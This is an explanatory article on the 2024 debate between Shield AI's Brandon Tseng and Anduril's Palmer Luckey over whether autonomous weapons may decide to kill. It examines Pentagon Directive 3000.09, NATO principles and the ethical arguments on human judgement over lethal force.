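# Shield AI, Anduril and Palmer Luckey on whether machines may decide to kill

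## What the two founders said in 2024 and how it was reported

Autonomous weapons can pick out and attack a target without a person choosing it first. Governments discuss them at the United Nations, and campaigners want a ban. In the autumn of 2024, the founders of two young American companies that build software for such weapons spoke about them roughly a week apart. Brandon Tseng of Shield AI said that humans will always make the decision to use lethal force. Palmer Luckey of Anduril Industries criticized the moral case against letting machines make it. A magazine-style interview that October presented the two men as being on opposite sides. How much they disagree depends a good deal on how terms are defined and on what each man was talking about.

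### The companies

Tseng is an engineer and former Navy SEAL officer who deployed twice to Afghanistan. He founded Shield AI in 2015 with his brother Ryan, an electrical engineer. Its main product, Hivemind, is mission autonomy software, which decides how an uncrewed vehicle carries out its task. This is a separate job from keeping the vehicle in the air. Tseng calls Hivemind an AI pilot, and its selling point is that a drone can carry on when an enemy jams GPS and radio. Shield AI has flown F-16 fighters with its software. It also builds the V-BAT, a drone that takes off vertically and mainly finds targets for other weapons to hit. In *Brandon Tseng’s Statement for U.S. House Armed Services Committee* (2024), Tseng named US Special Operations Command and the Coast Guard as established buyers of the V-BAT, and the Ukrainian military as a recent user. In 2026 Masters of Scale's *AI warfare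 and the race for a million-drone army*, a podcast interview with Tseng, put the company's value at nearly $13 billion. Tseng thought about two-thirds of the previous year's revenue had come from outside the United States.

Luckey made his name with the Oculus Rift, a virtual reality headset that he first built at 19, and sold Oculus to Facebook in 2014 for more than $2 billion. In 2017 he founded Anduril, which makes dozens of kinds of hardware and runs them on Lattice, its software platform for sensing, command and autonomy. Business Insider's *Anduril's Palmer Luckey slammed restrictions on AI use in the military* (2024) listed sentry towers along the Mexican border, hundreds of Altius-600M attack drones supplied to Ukraine, and a counter-drone contract worth almost $1 billion with Special Operations Command. In a TED talk that The Singju Post transcribed, Luckey also named autonomous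 fighter jets for the US Air Force and submarines the size of a school bus for the Australian Navy. In October 2025 he told a Washington audience that he saw Anduril as "kind of the gun store of our allies and partners", The Washington Times (2025) reported. Investors valued the company at $14 billion in August 2024, but that figure is too old to compare with Shield AI's 2026 valuation.

### What US policy requires, and what it leaves open

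Both companies sell to the Pentagon, so both work under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department first issued the directive in 2012, and the January 2023 revision was in force when the two men spoke. Its glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention ..."

People in the debate also use two informal phrases. A human "in the loop" must approve each attack before it happens, while a human "on the loop" supervises and can stop an attack but need not approve each one. The directive classes weapons of the second kind as autonomous, under the name "operator-supervised", even though a person can override them.

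Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if it engages only the individual targets or the specific group that an operator has selected. If an officer picks out one formation of enemy tanks and sends a missile after it, the missile is semi-autonomous even if it tracks the tanks and times its own attack. If the officer instead sets it to hit any tank of a certain model it comes across, the missile is an autonomous weapon, because the directive does not count a type of target as a specific group.

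The glossary has no entry for "fully autonomous weapon", the phrase that reporters and campaigners prefer. It generally means a weapon whose software makes the final decision to kill, but people use it loosely, as they do "the loop". Bob Safian, who interviewed Tseng for Masters of Scale, described Hivemind as letting drones operate "without a human in the loop". He seems to have meant without a remote pilot, so his description doesn't show who decides to fire.

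The directive's central requirement is that designers leave commanders and operators able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It never defines "appropriate", though it does spell out some of what this requires. A weapon must finish its attacks within a time and area that match its commander's intentions, and if it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". Operators need training and controls they can understand. But nothing requires the human judgment to come at the moment of firing. The officials who review a new weapon look for that judgment in the "planning and employment processes", so a commander may exercise much of it before launch, when choosing the weapon and where and when it may search for targets.

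Critics have complained about this vagueness for years. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clarify wording that had been ambiguous since 2012. The think tank CNAS (2023) also noted that the phrase had not changed, and said a change would have mattered because American diplomats have built their position at the United Nations around it.

For some weapons the directive adds a senior review. Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before it goes into service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. They check, among other things, the risk to people and objects that are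 not targets, the plans for testing and the legal advice. Four kinds of weapon skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, and select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by engaging only materiel;
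- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons or unarmed drones. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told the trade publication Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review.

The Defense Department's policy does not ban any weapons or require a person to approve each strike. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made both points about the 2012 version and added that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in department policy. The 2023 directive does not use the phrase either. Yet the belief that the policy forbids certain weapons is common inside and outside the department, according to the national security law site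 Lawfare.

### Three weeks in the autumn of 2024

On 16 September 2024 the House Armed Services Committee held a hearing in Santa Clara, California. Tseng testified with executives from Skydio, Palantir, Applied Intuition and Saildrone. No one from Anduril testified. The official transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Fielding Technology and Innovation* (2026), records two and a half hours of discussion about the Pentagon's slow procurement. Tseng wanted the military to describe its problems to industry instead of writing specifications, and to spend far more on AI pilots.

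No member of Congress asked whether software should be allowed to decide to kill. Carlos Gimenez, a Florida Republican, came close when he said that Americans would welcome machines that fight in place of young men and women. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, also came close when she said that an AI used in a strike needs near-perfect accuracy, while a commercial product can be less accurate. But she was asking how to bring commercial technology into the military, and the answer was about software purchasing and self-driving cars.

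About a week later, the reporter Margaux MacColl interviewed Tseng at Shield AI's office in Arlington, Virginia. MacColl (2024) raised the question of completely autonomous weapons, which she defined as those where "the AI itself decides when to kill". Tseng said that he had himself decided to use lethal force on the battlefield. "That is a human decision and it will always be a human decision," he told her, and he called this the position of Shield AI and the US military. When she asked what would happen if the United States changed that position, he dismissed the question as "a crazy hypothetical".

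Luckey spoke on Tuesday 1 October at Pepperdine University in Malibu, in conversation with the university's president, Jim Gash. About 400 people were in the theatre, and the university streamed the event live. Luckey alleged that America's adversaries were running "a shadow campaign" at the United Nations to trick Western countries into not using AI in weapons. He also criticised people who say that a robot should never decide who lives and who dies, asking what moral high ground there was in a landmine that cannot tell a school bus from a tank.

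Tseng and Luckey could not have been replying to each other. Tseng gave his interview before Luckey's talk, but MacColl published it afterwards, so Luckey had no published interview to reply to. In her article, she places the talk "a few days ago", and the copy on Shield AI's website is dated 9 October. Luckey's subject had in any case been set before the House hearing. Pepperdine University's *Anduril and Oculus VR Founder Palmer Luckey to Discuss Defense Technology* (2024), a notice dated 10 September, already advertised a discussion of "ethical applications of AI in defense."

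### How the contrast was made

MacColl drew the comparison between the two founders. She wrote that some founders' rhetoric had lately seemed to favour building fully autonomous weapons, gave Luckey's talk as her example, and in the next paragraph described Tseng as "firmly opposed" to such weapons. Shield AI then republished the whole article on its own website, including the passage on Luckey, under a headline about the AI weapon "No One Wants". The company had some reason to like the article, which presents Shield AI as the careful firm in a business that frightens people, at a competitor's expense, and was written by an independent reporter.

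Other accounts of the Pepperdine talk did not draw this contrast, and neither Business Insider nor Gizmodo mentioned Tseng. On 2 October, Business Insider treated the talk as an attack on restrictions on military AI in general. It quoted the remark about the shadow campaign but left out the landmine argument, and the only other executive it discussed was Alex Karp of Palantir. Gizmodo's *‘I’m a Propagandist’* (2024), published the same day, quoted the landmine argument, but it was a sceptical piece that focused more on Luckey's theory of why wars start and his cheerful admission that he will "twist the truth" to persuade people.

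Reports from closer to the event cover the argument about killing even less. Pepperdine University's *Palmer Luckey Receives President’s Award for Excellence in Freedom* (2024) describes Luckey's views on AI as a worry about "dumb AI being used by evil people". The student newspaper's report, *Palmer Luckey Opens the President’s Speaker Series* (Asatryan, 2024), covers Oculus, Ukraine and a new handheld games console, but not autonomous weapons. Neither report indicates that Luckey had taken a side in a dispute about who decides to kill.

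The idea of a divided industry persisted, though on thin evidence. In 2025 Thubron's *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives* reported on Luckey's appearance on Fox News Sunday. Luckey said that killing is too serious a matter "to not apply the best technology available to you", and that there is nothing moral about using worse technology so that you can say no robot ever decides. This comes close to the headline, but he was arguing about which tools to use and did not say that a person should have no part in the decision. In 2026 Safian told Tseng that critics see a moral red line here and that "different defense firms have different perspectives". He did not name the firms, and he may not have had Anduril in mind, since the only dispute he had mentioned earlier in the conversation was between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an AI developer.

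MacColl's contrast had some basis. Tseng named a limit and said his company keeps to it, while Luckey ridiculed people who want that kind of limit. From these statements alone, a customer or legislator who asked both firms to promise that no machine will ever decide to kill would have had reason to expect different answers.

The two remarks are different kinds of statement. Tseng was describing company policy in answer to a reporter's question. Luckey was attacking an argument in front of an audience, and no account of his talk has him announcing a rule for Anduril's weapons or a plan to build one that decides on its own to kill. The closest he came, in Business Insider's account, was to say that all of Anduril's technology operates autonomously, which applies to sentry towers as much as to attack drones. Someone who rejects the argument Luckey attacked could still keep a person in charge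 of every strike. A company that follows Tseng's principle could also sell software that does nearly everything except decide to kill.

The label "firmly opposed to fully autonomous weapons" is also MacColl's, not Tseng's, and it fits poorly with what Tseng had told the Senate ten months before. In *U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum on National Security*, Tseng (2023) cited Directive 3000.09, which allows autonomous weapons that pass review, as the standard Shield AI builds to. He also called the weaponization of autonomous systems "inevitable". His example was a 1980s anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that could search for Soviet vessels and attack them. He described it as "arguably the first operational fully autonomous weapon" and presented it to the senators as a technology that people had doubted at first and had come to trust.

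## Shield AI's position: the decision to kill belongs to a person

Brandon Tseng bases his argument on his service as a Navy SEAL officer, when he had to decide whether to use lethal force. He regards that as a moral decision. In the 2026 interview with Masters of Scale, he explained the machine's role through the military term "commander's intent", which means the purpose and limits that a commander sets for a mission. In his account, a person decides on the attack, and the software helps to "execute your intent" but should not form its own.

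Tseng's best evidence is his claim that for every Hellfire missile fired from a Predator drone, the military called off 25 missions because civilians might die or because nobody knew who was inside a building. Analysts studied each mission, estimating the danger to bystanders and the chance that they had the right man. If that is even roughly accurate, most of the judgement in such a campaign goes into deciding not to fire. An AI pilot that flies perfectly does not supply that judgement, though it may carry out the decision with less destruction, as Tseng expects. Another argument for leaving the decision to a person, which he did not raise, is that an officer who orders a strike can be questioned and punished afterwards, while a program cannot.

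The 25 to 1 ratio is a veteran's estimate, not a statistic. Tseng knows from experience what it is like to make the decision, but that doesn't establish that no machine should ever make it. He says he "fundamentally" believes this, and he has not said how he would answer someone who thought a machine would make fewer mistakes.

### From the Senate statement to the podcast

Tseng has described the rule more strongly over time. In his December 2023 statement to the Senate, he quoted Directive 3000.09 accurately, including the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". He also said that an AI pilot used for a "kinetic strike", meaning an attack with physical weapons, must be validated with the utmost certainty. He did not say that a person must make every decision to kill.

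By the autumn of 2024 he was saying that a person would always make the decision to kill, and that the US military took the same view. MacColl quoted his reasons for thinking this would not change: "Congress doesn't want that. No one wants that." In 2026 he told Masters of Scale that it is "100% a human decision", and that this is the policy of Shield AI, the Pentagon and NATO. He added that even America's adversaries have claimed to want the same.

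His account of the policy changed in those years, from a quotation to a paraphrase that goes further than the text. His own view may not have changed, since a written statement to senators calls for exact quotation and a podcast doesn't.

### What the Pentagon and NATO have actually agreed to

The directive does not say that a person must make each decision to kill. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the directive also does not require operators to be in constant control of a weapon.

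Tseng's statement is better supported if he was describing what the military does. Just Security says the natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorise deploying offensive fully autonomous weapons. It knows of no reports to the contrary, though the Pentagon has never directly said that this is its position. MacColl likewise wrote that the military does not buy such weapons, but does not stop companies from developing them.

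NATO's text is further from his description. Its 2021 artificial intelligence strategy commits members to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", a phrase that also appears in the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, and to "clear human responsibility". The NATO strategy also requires members to be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. None of this requires a human to make each lethal decision. A commander can be responsible for what a weapon does without having chosen its target, just as an officer can be responsible for what soldiers do out of sight.

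In a separate plan for autonomous systems, NATO explicitly addresses lethal autonomous weapons and aligns itself with principles that the parties to a UN treaty on conventional weapons endorsed in 2019. According to NATO's summary, those principles affirm that the law of war applies fully to such weapons and that the treaty is a suitable forum for discussing them. The plan does not ban the weapons or require a person to approve each attack. NATO's revised AI strategy restates the names of the six principles NATO adopted in 2021.

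Tseng said only that adversaries have "claimed" to want humans to decide. Just Security describes a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous and that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator.

American policy is also less settled than it looked in 2024. Tseng had dismissed a change in the American position as a crazy hypothetical, but by July 2026 the White House had given the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive that sets out that position, as part of a push to speed up the military's use of AI. The update need not remove human judgement from the directive.

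Tseng's claim about Congress has better support. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the headline of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). So at least some senators want what Tseng says Congress wants, and they seem to have thought that the Pentagon's existing policy did not ensure it.

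### Flying without a person and striking without one

Tseng treats flying and striking as separate matters, so he can sell software that works without a pilot and still insist that a person decide whether to attack anyone. Hivemind may steer, avoid obstacles, change its route and coordinate with other aircraft without that person's decision.

Some of the company's work fits this position. In CSIS's *Shield AI’s Ryan Tseng on Building an Autonomous Future for the DOD* (2025), his brother Ryan described how Ukrainian forces used a V-BAT drone to find a Russian air-defence system worth about $100 million. The V-BAT worked out the system's location without GPS but did not carry out the strike that then destroyed it.

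A test in June 2026 came closer to leaving the decision to kill to software. Shield AI (2026) and Destinus, a European arms maker, put Hivemind on the Hornet, a drone built to intercept other drones, and flew it at Segovia in Spain. They were rehearsing a mission designed for the Ruta, a Destinus aircraft that attacks ground targets. The software followed the terrain and took in new target information during the flight. It then carried out the final manoeuvre by itself, but "on operator command", which is consistent with Tseng's principle.

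The same press release also describes Hivemind more loosely, as letting machines "sense, decide, and act independently, within operator-defined parameters", under established command authority. An operator could limit those parameters to one vehicle at one crossroads or extend them to every vehicle in a district. Both would fit the description, but a person chooses the target only in the first case.

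Flying and striking are also hard to separate in some of the machines Shield AI now works on. Tseng told Masters of Scale that two engineers can build an AI pilot for a one-way attack drone in under two weeks, a job that four years earlier would have taken 150 engineers 18 months. Such a drone is itself the munition, so its last few seconds of flying are the strike. In air combat, much of the flying consists of getting into position to shoot. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Hivemind flew uncrewed US Air Force jets through tactics for fighting other aircraft from beyond visual range. For machines like these, who picked the target and how specifically matters more than whether software is flying.

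Tseng compared military AI to his self-driving Tesla, which will never decide to take off because nobody engineered it to. Autonomous systems, he said, will not make lethal decisions "if humans have not allowed them to do so." This reassurance rules out a machine exceeding its permissions, but a person could still give a machine permission to make those decisions.

### One person and a million drones

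Tseng's principle is hardest to reconcile with his own forecasts. He told MacColl that one person could command a million drones and that no technological limit prevented it. He compared this to *Ender's Game*, the 1985 novel in which a boy directs whole fleets, except that this commander would direct robots instead of people. The comparison is awkward for him because Ender thinks he is playing a training simulation and learns only after the last battle that the war was real.

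Suppose one person reviews every strike and spends 30 seconds on each. A thousand strikes would take 8 hours and 20 minutes, and a million would take about 347 days without sleep. In a force of a million drones, many would scout or carry radio relays instead of attacking. But even if only one in a hundred attacked, the reviewer would need about three and a half days without sleep. Thirty seconds is also very little time compared with how long the analysts Tseng remembers spent on their work.

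Tseng was talking about what technology permits, and his forecasts for the next five years are more modest. In May 2026 he told Taylor (2026), in *Shield AI president*, that he expected swarms of 20 to 100 AI-piloted machines to be normal within that time. He also expects every modern military to announce a million-drone force in the same period, but a force that size could have thousands of commanders. Even with far fewer drones, one person would have trouble deciding on every strike. If each decision takes 30 seconds, a hundred strikes would take 50 minutes, which is too long if the targets are moving or shooting back.

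So one person commanding a very large number of drones cannot decide on them one by one and has to approve a mission, an area or a class of target rather than each strike. Under the directive, a swarm sent against a whole class of target is an autonomous weapon system, even though a person gave the order and set its limits.

Tseng could reasonably reply that commanders have long authorised attacks in this way. The anti-ship Tomahawk he described to the senators worked like this. Just Security gives another example, the Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s. Whoever launched one of these weapons made a real decision, with consequences they could largely foresee.

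This works best for something like an air-defence radar, which can be identified by its signal and has few civilian lookalikes. It is less convincing for trucks, and much less so for people. An approval given in advance also weakens with time. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm after a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists, so it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it. It is also unclear how far the commander is responsible if the swarm hits something unlawful.

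The other half of the reply is that commanders share the work with their staffs, as they did in the operations centres Tseng knew in Afghanistan. At the same assumed 30 seconds per strike, about 1,040 reviewers could get through a million strikes in one eight-hour shift. A staff that size is large but hardly impossible for a major military. It would keep a person behind every strike, though the decisions would be spread across about a thousand people instead of resting with one.

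The bigger obstacle to having a person approve each strike is losing the radio link. Tseng says that GPS and communications are jammed on every mission in Ukraine. A drone that has lost contact can't send a picture to a reviewer. Unless someone chose its target before the link failed, either the drone holds its fire or the software chooses. Customers therefore need Hivemind most when it is hardest for a person to approve each strike as it happens.

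### A 75 percent hit rate

In June 2026 Ryan Tseng said in Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* that munitions assisted by Hivemind hit their targets at least 75% of the time in real conflicts. The figure comes from the company that sells the software, and its meaning depends on how many shots it covers and what counts as a hit. If the hit rate holds under jamming, it is a considerable achievement. It would also support Brandon Tseng's hope for a less destructive battlefield, because munitions that miss their targets can hit something else.

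But a hit rate measures whether the weapon reached its target, not whether the target was the right one to attack. If analysts mistake a farmer's lorry for a rocket launcher and the munition destroys the lorry, the strike counts as a hit.

More accurate weapons can even increase the harm done by bad choices of target. Suppose people or software choose 1,000 targets and get 900 of them right. With a 75% hit rate, the weapons destroy 675 correct targets and 75 wrong ones. If the hit rate rises to 95% and the choices stay the same, they destroy 855 correct targets and 95 wrong ones.

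Ryan Tseng seems aware of the difference. At CSIS he noted that Ukraine was sending about a million and a half drones a year into a war whose front lines barely moved. He attributed the lack of movement partly to a "targeting challenge", meaning too little information about where to send the drones and what they had done once there. He said the drones have to be "well placed". Shield AI's answer is better scouting, which helps people choose targets, but in the same conversation he described the end state as "hyper intelligent AI on every vehicle or weapon in the arsenal".

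### Customers abroad

Shield AI earns most of its revenue abroad. Romania, Indonesia and Japan have bought its surveillance drones, according to Fortune (2025). Safian, the Masters of Scale interviewer, said the company also has contracts in Taiwan, India and the Netherlands, and that Israel had used Shield AI's technology in Gaza.

Safian asked how far the company checks that customers use its products for a "just mission". Tseng said it largely can't. Shield AI would like the data from missions because it improves the product, but customers may edit or withhold it. He left the choice of customers to the State Department, which he said governs these exports. He conceded that not all the buyers share American values or laws, but argued that it is better for them to align with the United States, which can influence them over time, than with China, Iran or Russia. He said he had never totally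 disagreed with the department on a case. If a wide disagreement arose, he said, "it's something we could take a look at", but he did not expect one.

There is a reasonable case for this, since an elected government knows more about foreign states than a drone company does and has more right to set foreign policy. In addition, many of the company's exports are unarmed aircraft, which the directive does not cover. But permission to sell the technology to a buyer does not determine how targets are chosen later, which is what the principle Tseng defends is about. Tseng did not say that Shield AI requires foreign buyers to keep a person in charge of each strike.

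The policies he cited don't fill that gap. The directive applies to the US Defense Department and its parts. It requires officials to approve foreign sales of autonomous weapons through existing security procedures, but it sets no rules for how the buyer uses them. Human Rights Watch objected in 2023 that once such weapons leave the country, the United States loses exclusive control over them. NATO's principles are commitments by its members, which do not include Taiwan, India, Indonesia or Japan.

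When Safian asked whether he trusted the US military to use the technology justly, Tseng said he did, "absolutely", because he had been part of it. He had watched its analysts call off strikes. He gave no similar account of how the forces that now supply most of his company's revenue decide whether to strike.

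## Luckey's position: use the best technology and let government set the rules

Palmer Luckey, who never served in the military, reasons from results, whereas Tseng reasons from having once had to decide whether to kill. Luckey thinks killing is too serious to rule out any tool that might do less harm, and he would judge weapons case by case instead of rejecting a whole category. Luckey (2025), in *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III*, a TED talk with questions afterwards, offered two tests: "Is this ethical? Are people taking responsibility for this use of force?" "I love killer robots," a catchier line from the same session, is the first full quotation in Defence Connect's *No moral high ground in losing autonomous systems war, says Luckey*.

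Luckey's arguments for this view, some much better than others, concern landmines, radio jamming, diplomacy at the United Nations and the authority of elected government.

### The landmine and the school bus

The strongest form of the question Luckey asked at Pepperdine in 2024 concerns landmines. A rule that no robot may decide who dies allows an ordinary landmine, because a pressure fuse makes no decisions. The same rule seems to forbid a mine with a sensor and software that holds fire when a school bus drives over it, although that mine would kill fewer children. In the TED session, Luckey added that people have built pit traps and spike traps for thousands of years, and that naval mines still work on the same principle, in that someone makes the weapon and it does its violence later. He also named missiles that home in on radars, and Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, which can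 fire without a person approving each shot.

This is a good argument against an absolute rule, but it doesn't show that software chooses better than a person, because neither mine has a person choosing. A soldier can also watch a road and set off a mine by wire. Anyone who wants a human to decide would compare the smart mine with that soldier, who can see the bus but has to stay close enough to be shot at.

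The United States had not agreed to ban anti-personnel mines, contrary to a reply to Luckey in the 2024 interview with Tseng. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans them, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In October 2024 the United States had only a national policy, announced by the Biden administration in 2022, that confined these mines to the defence of South Korea. The first Trump administration had loosened the previous limits in 2020, so the policy was plainly less durable than a treaty. In November 2024 Biden agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Support for the ban has weakened elsewhere too. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records a vote of 159 to 1 in favour of the convention, with Russia against, amid reports that several members intended to leave it.

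The rejoinder also does not apply to Luckey's example. The Ottawa Convention covers mines that a person sets off. It allows anti-vehicle mines, such as those meant for tanks, and a bus is heavy enough to trigger many of them. A separate protocol, to which the United States does belong, restricts how armies use anti-vehicle mines but does not ban them. It is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments have been discussing autonomous weapons.

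### Jamming and larger bombs

Gizmodo reported that Luckey, speaking at Pepperdine, asked what moral victory there was in "being forced to use larger bombs with more collateral damage" because the West is not allowed to use systems that get through Russian or Chinese jamming. He is right that a less accurate weapon needs a larger bomb. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the amount of explosive. If jamming doubles the distance by which a weapon usually misses, the weapon needs about eight times as much explosive to damage its target as badly, and it spreads that damage over about four times the area. Anduril's Altius drone carries a warhead of up to 30 pounds, so a replacement that missed by twice as much would need one of about 240 pounds.

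Jamming also cuts the link to the operator, the same problem that makes customers want Hivemind. Michigan Public's *He created Oculus headsets as a teenager*, an NPR report from July 2024, says Anduril's solution is to program the Altius before take-off to look for Russian tanks or other targets, after which it needs no guidance. Luckey told the TED audience that an enemy can defeat a remotely piloted system by breaking "the remote part", and that he expects wars too large for each machine to have its own operator.

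But a semi-autonomous weapon can also get past a jammer, because a person chooses its target before launch and the software only has to steer. That gives the precision Luckey wants. No American rule, including the Pentagon's directive, requires the military to use bigger bombs instead.

His argument supports full autonomy when the target moves and nobody knows exactly where it is. If an officer knows only that there are tanks somewhere in a wood, the traditional option is to shell the wood. A drone that searched it and attacked only tanks would probably do less harm. But the officer could also wait, or use a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable, as both sides in Ukraine do. A jammer cannot block the cable, although the cable limits the drone's range. Jamming that stops an operator from guiding a drone also stops the operator from calling it off.

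### Destroyers, fishing boats and people

In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2026), Peter Robinson read Luckey a warning by Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, that nobody can tell what will happen when AI fighter planes from opposing sides meet. Luckey disagreed. He said engineers can build "formally verifiable software" that responds the same way every time, and that chatbots are radically different from the software that flies a fighter. He said a Chinese destroyer's heat, outline, radio emissions and wake are so distinctive that he would bet his life on the software never mistaking a fishing boat for one.

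He is probably right about the destroyer, because a large warship is hard to disguise and few civilian vessels look like one. But software that always gives the same answer can be wrong every time. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, can't help where nobody knows how to write the specification. It also doesn't settle Kissinger's worry about two systems reacting to each other, since an engineer who has verified one aircraft's software still doesn't know what the enemy's will do.

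Lawful targets are much harder to identify among people than among ships. Under the law of war, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they are taking a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain it when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Neither change alters a person's heat signature. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding his goats.

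Fighters are also usually a small minority of the people in an area, which makes even a good classifier dangerous. In a district of 2,000 people, 100 of them fighters, software that correctly classifies 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians would mark 95 fighters for attack, along with 95 of the 1,900 civilians. Half of the people it marked would be civilians, although its makers could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy.

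People also make terrible mistakes. In August 2021 American drone operators in Kabul followed a white Toyota for hours before a strike on it killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The older machines that Luckey cites have a mixed record. An incident in 1988 supports his case. The crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was diving to attack, killing 290 people, although the ship's system had correctly shown it climbing. An incident during the 2003 invasion of Iraq counts against him. An American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both men aboard. Neither incident shows whether software could cope with a crowded street.

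### Anduril's record

Luckey's argument for using the best available technology depends on how well that technology works. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen drone boats using Anduril's software had failed during a US Navy test off California, and that sailors had warned of possible loss of life. A test of an Anduril counter-drone system had started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. The newspaper also reported that soldiers in Ukraine found that Altius drones crashed and missed their targets, and that Ukraine's security service stopped using them in 2024. Anduril replied that such failures are normal when a company develops weapons quickly and are not signs of a fundamental flaw.

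That is a fair answer about the tests, which are meant to find faults. It is less convincing about Ukraine, where the Altius was supposed to solve the problem Luckey describes. The report concerned machines that broke down or missed. It included no claim that Anduril's software had picked out civilians as targets, so it doesn't show how well the software tells a tank from a bus. It still gives a commander reason to ask for test results before accepting that an Anduril drone would do less harm than the alternative.

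People working closely with Ukraine's military told NPR in 2024 that new weapons from a range of companies, not only Anduril, had flaws and had not performed as advertised. Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, said he had heard Ukrainian estimates that a given drone typically lasts about four weeks in Ukraine. He said what matters is how fast a company can adapt.

Speed is central to Luckey's pitch. He told the TED audience that Lattice lets Anduril update weapons "at the speed of code", and he told the Hoover Institution that his staff change features in the field. Such frequent changes are in tension with his confidence in verified software. A proof or a test covers only the version that engineers examined, and they may have to repeat it if they change how a drone recognises vehicles. An army that needs new software every month has to repeat that work every month or trust that the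 new version is as reliable as the old one.

### Responsibility and dignity

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in his 2007 paper *Killer Robots* that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He considered a case in which an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. He thought it unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned of the risk or could not have predicted what the machine would learn. He also thought it unfair to blame a commander who could not control the machine's choice, and meaningless to punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

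Luckey's own test, whether people take responsibility for the use of force, suggests a reply to Sparrow. A commander who knows how often a weapon errs and launches it anyway can answer for the errors. Schimpf made a related point to Michigan Public, saying that Anduril aims to make human decision-makers more effective and more accountable, not to take them "out of the loop". The reply to Sparrow works for weapons whose behaviour a commander can foresee. It weakens as the software becomes harder to predict, and Sparrow's argument was already strongest for unpredictable weapons. Accountability can also fail when people make every decision, as after the Kabul strike, for which the Pentagon punished nobody.

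Better software does not answer the objection from human dignity. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in the *International Review of the Red Cross* in 2012 that killing someone is arbitrary unless a person has considered the reasons for taking that life. A program that matches sensor readings to a target profile does not consider reasons, however accurate it is. On this view, Luckey's clever landmine may be wrong to use even if it is an improvement. But ordinary artillery also kills people whom nobody has considered individually, and it is not obvious why killing them with a shell is more respectful. Asaro's defenders can reply that the gunner's commander at least weighed an attack on a particular place at a particular time.

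In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, a leading critic of autonomous weapons, recommended banning those that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict or explain. It would allow the rest, with limits on the kinds of target, the area and duration of an attack, and use near civilians. These rules might well permit Luckey's favourite example, a weapon that hunts destroyers in the open sea. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (August 2026) quoted a warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

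The roboticist Ronald Arkin has given a fuller defence of Luckey's general position than Luckey has. In a 2010 article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, Arkin argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers. He reasoned that a robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until the target is certain, and that it would not act out of revenge for a dead friend. Arkin cited a US Army survey in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. He also proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each proposed attack against the laws of war and block any that broke them.

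Arkin's evidence shows how badly people can behave in war, but not that a robot can recognise a surrender. His governor would have to identify civilians before it could protect them. He presented the better-behaved robot as a goal for researchers, whereas Luckey is defending products his company already sells.

### The alleged campaign at the United Nations

Luckey's least supported claim is that adversaries are running a "shadow campaign" at the United Nations. Gizmodo quoted the allegation but no evidence for it. The best case for something like it rests on China's position. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them, and it defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would have qualified. A treaty on those terms would restrict China little. Even without a secret campaign, it is reasonable to fear that democracies, with their courts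 and newspapers, would obey a ban more faithfully than autocracies would.

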